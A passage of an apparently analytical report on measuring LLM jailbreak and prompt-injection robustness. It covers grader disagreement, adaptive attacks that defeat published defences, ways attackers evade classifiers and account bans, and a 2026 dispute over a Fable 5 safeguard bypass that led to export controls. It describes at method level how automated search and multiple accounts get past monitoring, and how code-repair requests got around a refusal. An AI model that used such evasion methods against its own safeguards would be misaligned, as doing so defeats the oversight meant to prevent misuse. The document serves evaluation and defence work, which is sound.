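*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing graders on the same 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, an older model. The set excluded obvious refusals, which almost any grader can recognise. People labelled each response, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the model interpreted the harmful request correctly and answered it completely.

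The eight graders were right between 29 and 81 percent of the time. Only 73 of the 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, so a grader that labeled every response a failure would have been right 78 percent of the time, nearly as often as the best of the eight. Two of the eight detected none of the successful jailbreaks.

The attack success rate can depend almost entirely on the choice of grader. Human labelers counted 22 percent of these responses as successes. The published precision and recall figures imply that the grader from StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to avoid giving credit for empty answers, would have counted about 8 percent, HarmBench's grader 34 percent, and the grader from the JailbreakRadar benchmark 92 percent. Two papers could therefore report very different results for the same attack on the same model.

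JailMeter, the grader that Huang and colleagues propose, first removes material unrelated to the original request and then judges what remains. It matched human labels 97 percent of the time. The comparison favours it somewhat, because those labels follow the definition of success that JailMeter was built to apply. It might do worse on a benchmark that also counts partial help as harmful.

MLCommons calls a response unsafe if it gives actionable help or treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. A response that endorses a crime without explaining how to commit it would therefore count as unsafe, but it would not count as a successful attack under FAR.AI's rubric. The MLCommons definition makes sense for a benchmark that includes hate and self-harm, where words alone can cause harm.

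Its grader also errs in the opposite direction from FAR.AI's. Checked against human labels, it missed 16.4 percent of unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. Maple and colleagues tuned it to limit missed unsafe responses, which they consider the more serious mistake.

Those error rates can't be right for the benchmark as a whole. If the grader had wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe responses throughout, it would have flagged at least that share of all responses, however safe the models were. It flagged only 11.08 percent without jailbreaks and 18.65 percent with them. Presumably the 859 responses in the check were harder to grade on average than those in the full test, so the grader's error rate on the full test is unknown. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the unsafe-response rates as precise.

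### Comparing against plain requests

Models sometimes answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, so an attack success rate can overstate the jailbreak's effect. MLCommons therefore sends each of its 264 requests both with and without a jailbreak and reports the difference in the share of unsafe responses. Across eight models with public weights and eleven attacks, jailbreaks raised that share by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08 to 18.65 percent.

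The models behind this average differed widely. The increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. This would mean that the safeguards had worked if those three models recognised the jailbreaks, but they may instead have failed to understand the altered requests or answered in a form that the grader couldn't read.

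The increase was largest for violent crime, where the unsafe share rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent under attack. The first figure is quite uncertain because it represents just 3 of 192 responses, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Jailbreaks can therefore make a big difference even in a category where models refuse nearly every plain request. For sexual content, the unsafe share fell slightly under attack, from 20.31 to 17.67 percent.

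FAR.AI used a stricter baseline. It made each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted the model as compliant if any of the ten answers passed the grader. Fable 5 complied with none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15. Gemini's weakness therefore appeared almost entirely under attack, and a test using only plain requests would have rated it about as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol.

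### Why another study got harmful answers from Fable 5

A month before FAR.AI's leaderboard, Franco (2026) reported hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 requests in ten categories, including insults, misinformation, fraud, child safety and cybersecurity. In the strongest attack, a second model revised its prompts based on the target's answers. This attack succeeded on 6.1 percent of requests to Fable 5 and 11.5 percent of those to Opus 4.8.

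This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because the two studies counted different things. Franco's search could write a new prompt for every request, so its 477 successes against Fable 5 may have come from 477 narrow jailbreaks. FAR.AI looked for one combination that works on 75 percent of a domain. Even if the whole search counts as a single technique, as it might under Anthropic's definition, 6.1 percent is far below 75 percent.

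Franco's search also covered different subjects from FAR.AI's tests, and most of its successes came from categories outside FAR.AI's five domains. In cybersecurity, which FAR.AI also tested and where Anthropic uses dedicated classifiers, the search succeeded on only 3 requests to Fable 5, or 0.4 percent. The successes outside FAR.AI's domains are evidence of weaknesses in Fable 5's general safety training, which matter for a company that offers the model to the public, but they provide little evidence about its protection against the most serious misuse.

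Finally, Franco's most successful attack adapted to the target, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. When Franco used fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play templates, only 21 of nearly 47,000 attempts on Fable 5 succeeded. In a later revision of the paper (2026), Franco concludes that such disguises are no longer viable against leading models. That conclusion is too broad to draw from two Anthropic models. FAR.AI's fixed attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro many times, although they included more than disguises.

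Franco also calls the models "reliably breakable". The phrase is fair if it means that an attacker with thousands of different requests will get some harmful answers, but misleading about an attacker with one particular request, who would usually fail. The study didn't model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, which Franco expects would reduce real-world success further.

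The revision shows how much Franco's results depended on the graders. In June, at least two of three judge models had to confirm each apparent success. The revision required at least four of five. On the same attack, the success rate fell to 5.0 percent for Fable 5 and 8.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The revision also added Fable 5.1 and reported how the results for two attacks, the search and a simpler one based on persuasion, change with the number of judges who must agree.

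| Model | One judge is enough | Three must agree | Four must agree (main results) | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is the least robust depends on the rule. The strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20 percent of the apparent successes, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed about two-thirds. If all five judges must agree, one strict judge can reject a success that the other four confirmed.

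The attack success rate for Fable 5.1 in the main results is three times that for Fable 5, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the two are about equally robust. However, Anthropic tested hacking tasks, and Franco's success rates in cybersecurity were low for both models, at 0.28 percent for Fable 5 and 1.17 percent for Fable 5.1. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 and didn't test Fable 5 with it, so some of the apparent decline in robustness may reflect a better attacker.

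Fable 5 returned an answer to 56 percent of attempts in these two attacks, and Opus 4.8 to 91 percent. Among the attempts that got an answer, the search succeeded roughly 10 percent of the time on both models. Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage against the search comes largely from declining more often. Declining still protects against attack, since an attacker who gets no answer gains nothing. But Franco didn't measure how often either model declines harmless requests, so the study can't show how much this hinders ordinary users.

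### Results that change with the settings

Most automated tests attack a model in one setting, usually without any standing instructions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attacks the same and added ordinary instructions describing a personality, none of which mentioned safety. This raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, from 2 percent of requests to 58 percent. Instructions of the same kind lowered another attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54 percent to 2 percent.

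In 18 of 21 pairings of a model and an attack, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher success rate than the default setting. On its own, this count is weak evidence that settings matter, because if all six were equally likely to come out highest, one of the five personalities would beat the default in five-sixths of pairings, or 17 or 18 of the 21. The size of the differences between settings is better evidence. The researchers had also developed the attacks against the default setting, which should have given it the highest success rates.

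All seven models were small, dated from 2023 or 2024, and were tested without separate classifiers. Current commercial systems may be more stable, since a classifier that reads only the conversation text may not be affected by the model's personality in the same way. A company building its own chatbot on a tested model would still be wise to repeat the test with its own instructions.

Other settings can matter as much. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which compares 15 models, found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast coincided with a drop of about 45 percentage points in the success rate of attacks that run over several messages. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning level, so the model might be even easier to jailbreak at a lower one.

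The number of messages can change the results too. Cisco's attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 percent of the time with a single message and 24.68 percent of the time with several. Against three Amazon models, the attacks succeeded less often with several messages than with one. Some of the 15 models would therefore rank differently in single-message tests than in longer conversations.

Published rankings disagree. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from a company that sells security products, placed GPT-5.5 low in the table with a score of 65.35, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, scored 98.32 in the May edition. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any of its five domains. Both results may be correct, because an overall score and a count of universal jailbreaks measure different things, but each on its own would give a customer a very different impression of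 the model.

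## Attacks designed for the defence being tested

FAR.AI's leaderboard and many other automated tests use only static attacks. But a determined attacker can study a safeguard, see what it blocks and try something else. Testers imitate this with adaptive attacks, some designed for a particular defence.

### Why a fixed list can mislead

A list of known attacks records what worked on older systems. Even if developers haven't trained a model on those attacks, an attack tuned to one defence may fail against a new one because of incidental problems that an attacker could easily fix. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore say it is not enough to run even the best existing attacks with their usual settings.

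They also give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A test with a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 percent chance of including a failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. An attacker may find the failure quickly by using each result to choose the next input, rather than choosing at random.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers learned this from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and a picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers published many defences against these pictures, but others soon broke most of them.

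In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten recent methods for detecting altered pictures and bypassed all of them by tailoring an attack to each. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker didn't know which one was in use.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Standard attacks calculate which small change to a picture will most increase the classifier's error. Seven of the defences made that calculation useless, but pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers searched for them in other ways and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. An eighth defence, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, held up as its creators had claimed, and the classifier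 still labelled 47 percent of pictures correctly under attack. Testing with attacks designed for each defence can therefore distinguish better defences from worse ones.

Adaptive tests then became normal. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no papers on defences included them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team still broke all thirteen of the recent defences it studied, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack tailored to an earlier defence. The team's successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single one would have broken all thirteen defences. The quality of an adaptive test therefore depends on how well the tester understands why the particular defence might fail.

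The 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues set out rules for such tests. Researchers should state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and try as hard as they can to break it. They should also try any new attack on a defence already known to be weak, to check that the attack works. The paper includes a checklist but warns that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound test. Athalye and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2018, when they listed five signs of a flaw called gradient obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers still came to treat the signs as a conclusive test, although the signs don't identify every case.

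### Twelve language model defences, tested again

By 2025, much of the research on language models had returned to testing against fixed lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate filters, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The team used automated attacks that improve in response to results, and also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

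Only two of the twelve tests concerned jailbreaks. The automated attacks succeeded 98 percent of the time against one defence, RPO, and 100 percent against the other, Circuit Breakers. The other ten tests concerned prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that Gray Swan's Arena also tests. A fixed attack had a reported success rate of 2 percent against MetaSecAlign, one of the defences in these ten tests, but the adaptive search succeeded 96 percent of the time.

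The team also tested seven defences on two commercial models, using 80 scenarios in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel. The table compares a fixed attack with the adaptive search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
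| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing could have got a perfect score in that test. A more useful comparison comes from the adaptive search, in which Spotlighting and PIGuard prevented a fair number of attacks on GPT-5 Mini, while PromptGuard made no difference. Chance could explain the gap between Protect AI's 81 percent and 75 percent.

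PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but with it Gemini completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent without a defence.

Some of the test's conditions favoured the attacker. The fixed attack was a single template, so a broad collection like FAR.AI's would probably have done better and narrowed the gap. The search used against the filters had access to their confidence scores, which an outsider normally can't see. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken rather than what resources that would take. Their results are good evidence that the original success rates were far too low, but they don't measure the risk to a product with several layers of safeguards.

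### People against automated search

Human attackers and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69 percent of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

Much of that gap comes from comparing a crowd with a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would improve the search considerably. They still recommend human testing, because people found attacks that the search missed.

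Developers have begun to publish results from adaptive attackers too. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports that one such attacker succeeded on 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09 percent with safeguards. Newer models appear to be harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2 percent against Opus 5. These rates are far below those of 2025, but if each attempt had an independent 2.09 percent chance of success, an attacker would still have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

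The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that automated search got past deployed classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of testing by humans.

### Whether monitoring can stop the search

Defenders can reply that the developer can ban an account long before an automated search succeeds, because the search sends many queries and the classifiers flag a large share of them. In the institute's tests, the search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's, on accounts exempt from bans. The institute expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

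Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, found that image classifiers flagged at least half the queries in the attacks the paper examined. Their redesigned attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some versions needed hundreds of times as many unflagged queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) responds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

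The protection this gives depends on how many accounts the attacker can get. Suppose classifiers flag half of 660,000 queries and the developer bans each account after 100 flags. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which is too many for most people working alone but not for a wealthy organisation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic banned them, according to the company's statement in The Hacker News (2026). The comparison is rough because those accounts were probably harder to spot than ones that constantly set off a biology classifier.

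Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total covers all kinds of violations, and it doesn't measure how much an attacker could do before a ban or how many banned users came back.

Relying on bans has two other problems. Attackers may break weaker defences before anyone notices. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. And even if someone loses many accounts while finding a universal jailbreak, it still works for people whose accounts have not been flagged.

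Developers can also look for patterns across many queries instead of judging each one separately. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed this for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested it on language models, using 35 harmful requests, in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. Monitoring groups of similar queries cut the success rate of one automated attack from 77 percent to 0 and that of another from 80 percent to 9. Attacks adapted to the monitoring, however, succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. The monitoring also blocked 3.5 percent of harmless queries, ten times as many as a classifier that judged each query separately.

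This doesn't show that bans would fail, because the monitor had no information about accounts and the attacker could send up to 250,000 queries per request without losing an account. Sabolić and colleagues also built their defences from general-purpose models, which may be weaker than specially trained classifiers. They counted an attack as successful if it got past the defence, whether or not a model would then have given a useful answer.

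### What a test would have to count

Debenedetti and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

Q × c + F × f,

where Q is the total number of queries, c is the cost of sending one, F is the number of flagged queries and f is the extra cost of each flag. They recommend that researchers always publish both Q and F, because the value of f varies between services.

An invented example shows why both are necessary. Attack A needs 100,000 queries and raises 1,000 flags, while attack B needs 2,000 queries and raises 1,500 flags. Each query costs a tenth of a cent and each new account costs $5. If the developer bans an account after 10 flags, each flag costs the attacker 50 cents, so A costs $600 and B costs $752. If the ban comes after 100 flags, A costs $150 and B costs $77. Counting only queries would make B look cheaper in both cases.

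Published measures often rely on query counts alone. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, report serious breaks per thousand red-teaming queries. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) comes closer to what is needed because it measures both how easily a defender can detect misuse and how much the misuse helps the attacker.

Testers would have to leave bans on to find out whether they work. They would use ordinary accounts, replace each one the developer bans, and record the queries sent, the flags raised and the accounts lost before the first success. The time between a flag and the ban matters too, because a ban that comes the next day won't stop a search that takes an hour. Testers should also repeat the search with bans off. Otherwise a failed search might only mean that the developer recognised the testers, and nobody would learn how strong the classifiers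 are on their own.

### How much to tell the testers

Carlini and colleagues recommend giving testers full knowledge of how a defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A password can meet both conditions. The boundary between what a classifier blocks and what it allows fails the second condition, because attackers learn something about it from every blocked query.

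Keeping a defence's details secret helps the defender a little. Against MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76 percent of the time on a Llama model with no details of the defence and 95 percent of the time with full details. In Sabolić and colleagues' experiments, one adapted attack succeeded 97 percent of the time when the attacker knew which component the defender used to compare queries, and at least 89 percent of the time when the attacker had to substitute a different one.

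Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human red-teamers about every defence in the system. One objection is that most people who misuse a chatbot know very little about its safeguards, so a well-informed expert's success can exaggerate the danger. Details given to hundreds of bounty participants may also leak, and a company may reasonably want time to change its classifiers before attackers understand them. But these are better reasons to limit who gets the information than to withhold it from everyone.

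Full knowledge also saves testers days of learning how a defence behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the attacker this knowledge for all but one of their seven safeguards, which they couldn't test adaptively within their budget. They note that their tests were harder than those in the original papers, so a worse score doesn't mean that the earlier measurements were wrong.

A developer who can afford it should use two groups of testers with similar skill, giving one group full details of the safeguard and the other only what a customer can see. If the informed group breaks the system in a day and the other group still hasn't after a month, the safeguard depends heavily on secrecy, and the developer should plan for those details to leak.

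## Jailbreaks and misuse reported after release

Once a model is released, anyone can attack it for as long as they like, including criminals who want to use its answers rather than win a prize. These attackers may find weaknesses that testers missed, but reports of their attacks are harder to interpret than test results, because nobody counts the failed attempts and outsiders often can't tell which model wrote an answer.

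The number of people searching for a bypass makes a large difference by itself. Suppose a bypass takes 10,000 hours of searching to find on average, and every hour has the same chance of success. A 1,000-hour test would miss it about 90 percent of the time. If 100,000 users each searched for an hour, the chance that all of them would miss it is about 1 in 22,000. Real users copy one another's ideas, so their searches are less effective than this calculation assumes, but they still try many things that a small team wouldn't.

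Real attackers can also ignore the rules of a test, for example by switching to another model when one refuses or by buying a jailbreak from somebody else. Outside researchers can run large controlled studies too, such as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*.

### What a claim has to show

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, the well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. Its reasons are useful for checking such claims, though the company was judging its own product.

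For a reported jailbreak to count against the safeguards, it has to produce content they are meant to stop. Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. That distinction helps engineers find the fault, but for everyone else the question is whether the user got dangerous help, whichever layer failed.

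A reported jailbreak also counts only if the answer came from the protected model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 hadn't written some of Pliny's examples. Pliny may have made an honest mistake, because Fable 5 automatically routes many sensitive requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A screenshot can't prove which model answered. The developer can check its records, but outsiders have to trust the developer's account of them.

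Other people must be able to reproduce the result. If a technique works 5 percent of the time, someone who tries it 60 times has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and a screenshot of that success would look the same as one from a technique that works every time. A checker therefore needs the technique itself, new conversations, requests that the claimant didn't choose, and a count of all attempts.

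A reported jailbreak is hard to verify when the claimant keeps the technique secret, as with a claim of 24 July 2026 that one technique worked on all leading models. Secrecy protects the public until the weakness is fixed, but an announcement alone doesn't show that the technique works or that developers have since fixed the weakness. It only gives developers something to investigate. The claimant could give the technique to a body such as AISI, which could try it on new requests and publish each model's results without describing the method.

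Finally, the answer has to give an attacker more than other tools would. Anthropic said that the answers Fable 5 did write contained only general information that was already public. An expert in the subject would have to confirm this, because a layperson can mistake a fluent but useless answer about chemistry for a dangerous one, or a dangerous answer for a useless one.

SecurityWeek reports Anthropic's findings but no independent check of them, so Pliny's claim is better described as unproven than refuted. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had got past the restriction on cyberattacks within days. He is right if any answer that the classifiers should have blocked counts as a bypass, but Anthropic's conditions require more.

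A systematic count of jailbreaks is more informative than a single claim of one. *One jailbreak made headlines*, by the security group 0DIN, reports 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before testing was finished. The shorter test may partly explain why Fable 5's count is lower. The counts also don't show how much harm each jailbreak could do.

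### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, which has fewer safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reconstruct the events from what people on both sides said. Anthropic has published its own account.

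| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US officials that his researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
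| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Jassy raised the matter on a call that officials had scheduled to discuss something else, and they encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models. Amazon had already reported its findings to Anthropic. Amazon had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to exaggerate.

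US law treats giving a controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's report. She describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

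Anthropic's testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release, yet Amazon reported this technique to the government within two days of launch. One likely reason is that many of the earlier tests used openly malicious tasks, such as building ransomware. A technique that mostly gets a model to repair code would do poorly on those tasks, and testers who noticed it might have thought it too minor to pursue.

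Commentators initially disagreed about which jailbreak had led to the order. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) suggested that it was AISI's partial jailbreak, while 0DIN blamed the publicity around Pliny. The evidence that Amazon's report led to the order is much stronger, because Anthropic and people close to both sides agree that it did.

### The government's case

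Officials could start from Anthropic's own repeated warnings that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release because of their hacking abilities. Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model with added safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the safeguards that separate the public model from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos.

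If those safeguards have a weakness, a modest first demonstration offers limited reassurance, because Amazon's researchers had only a couple of days and a hostile state could spend months looking for something worse. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market didn't present the same threat because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. Officials wanted any model at that level to go through the government first, to be sure its security agencies were ready.

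Sacks also said that the government first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he refused. The government then issued the order reluctantly, Sacks said, and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report in which officials said they had "proof" of a security problem and called the controls a last resort after hours of begging. Another source told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order if it had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the model or pause access.

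The two sides disagree about how much warning there was. According to Axios, an official said the talks began early on Friday and lasted hours. The source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company says officials didn't object.

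Officials may have had reasons beyond Amazon's report. At least five other companies contacted them about Fable 5 that week. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan (2026) adds in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear what evidence officials had, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised the issue with it.

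Trust had already suffered over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

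This history helps explain why the order included Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users were vetted partners who already had access to what Fable 5's safeguards blocked, so a bypass of Fable 5 gave them almost nothing new. Worries about foreign access explain that part of the order better than the bypass does. Sacks rejected suggestions that the order was connected to an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

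### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass of a kind that affects every model. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding, and said that applying the same standard generally would stop all new releases. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

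Anthropic's main technical argument was about uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. It later reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have obtained elsewhere.

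But the comparison is better evidence about the flaws in Amazon's sample than about the limits of the technique, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish the strongest model from the weakest. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a more informative test would apply the technique to Fable 5 on code with flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 found them, the bypass would provide a real gain in capability. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

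In its first statement, Anthropic also described the flaws as previously known, but Moussouris says the researchers planted some new ones. This matters because a model may recognise a published flaw from its training data but has to discover a planted one. Anthropic's later comparison covers the flaws that Fable 5 identified in the report, so the discrepancy doesn't overturn its argument, but the first description made the result sound less impressive than it was.

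### What outside experts thought

Most of the security experts who spoke publicly opposed the order. Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, argued that finding flaws, repairing them and testing the repairs is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. She thought developers couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour without making their models worse at this work. Anthropic had asked her to review the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

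Her description doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets. The request can be both ordinary defensive work and a way around a safeguard.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that Fable 5 wasn't uniquely good at finding flaws and that taking it away would hurt defenders. Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence of what practitioners think about such tools in general, but weak evidence about this bypass.

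Other critics objected to the government's methods. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. Companies would have less reason to share minor test findings if they expected those findings to cause a recall.

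### Why the same facts can support either decision

Both sides could agree that Amazon got past a safeguard, that other models could find the flaws it showed, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. They could still disagree about whether to withdraw the model. Let p be the chance that, before a repair, someone uses the bypass to cause serious harm that other tools wouldn't have made possible. Let H be the cost of that harm and C the cost of withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is worthwhile if

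p × H > C.

If the harm would cost $50 billion and withdrawing the model would cost $500 million, both invented figures, the threshold for p is 1 percent. An official who puts p at 3 percent would withdraw the model, while an engineer who puts it at 0.1 percent would leave it on sale. Amazon's report wasn't enough to determine p, because p depends on what attackers would find next and how soon the developer could stop them.

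Anthropic and the officials also disagreed about the consequences of withdrawing the model. For Anthropic, these included the lost work of its customers, especially those defending computer systems. Officials saw a pause that Anthropic could end by repairing the model. The two sides also differed on who had to prove what while the evidence was incomplete. Anthropic wanted evidence of harmful results before a recall, whereas officials wanted the weakness repaired if the model was to stay on sale.

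Anthropic's warning about a general rule is persuasive if the rule applies to every narrow bypass of every model. Officials said they were applying it only to models at the level of Mythos. But according to press accounts, they also demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many experts say no developer knows how to build those. A rule that strict would keep every model at that level off the market indefinitely.

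### The repair and its cost

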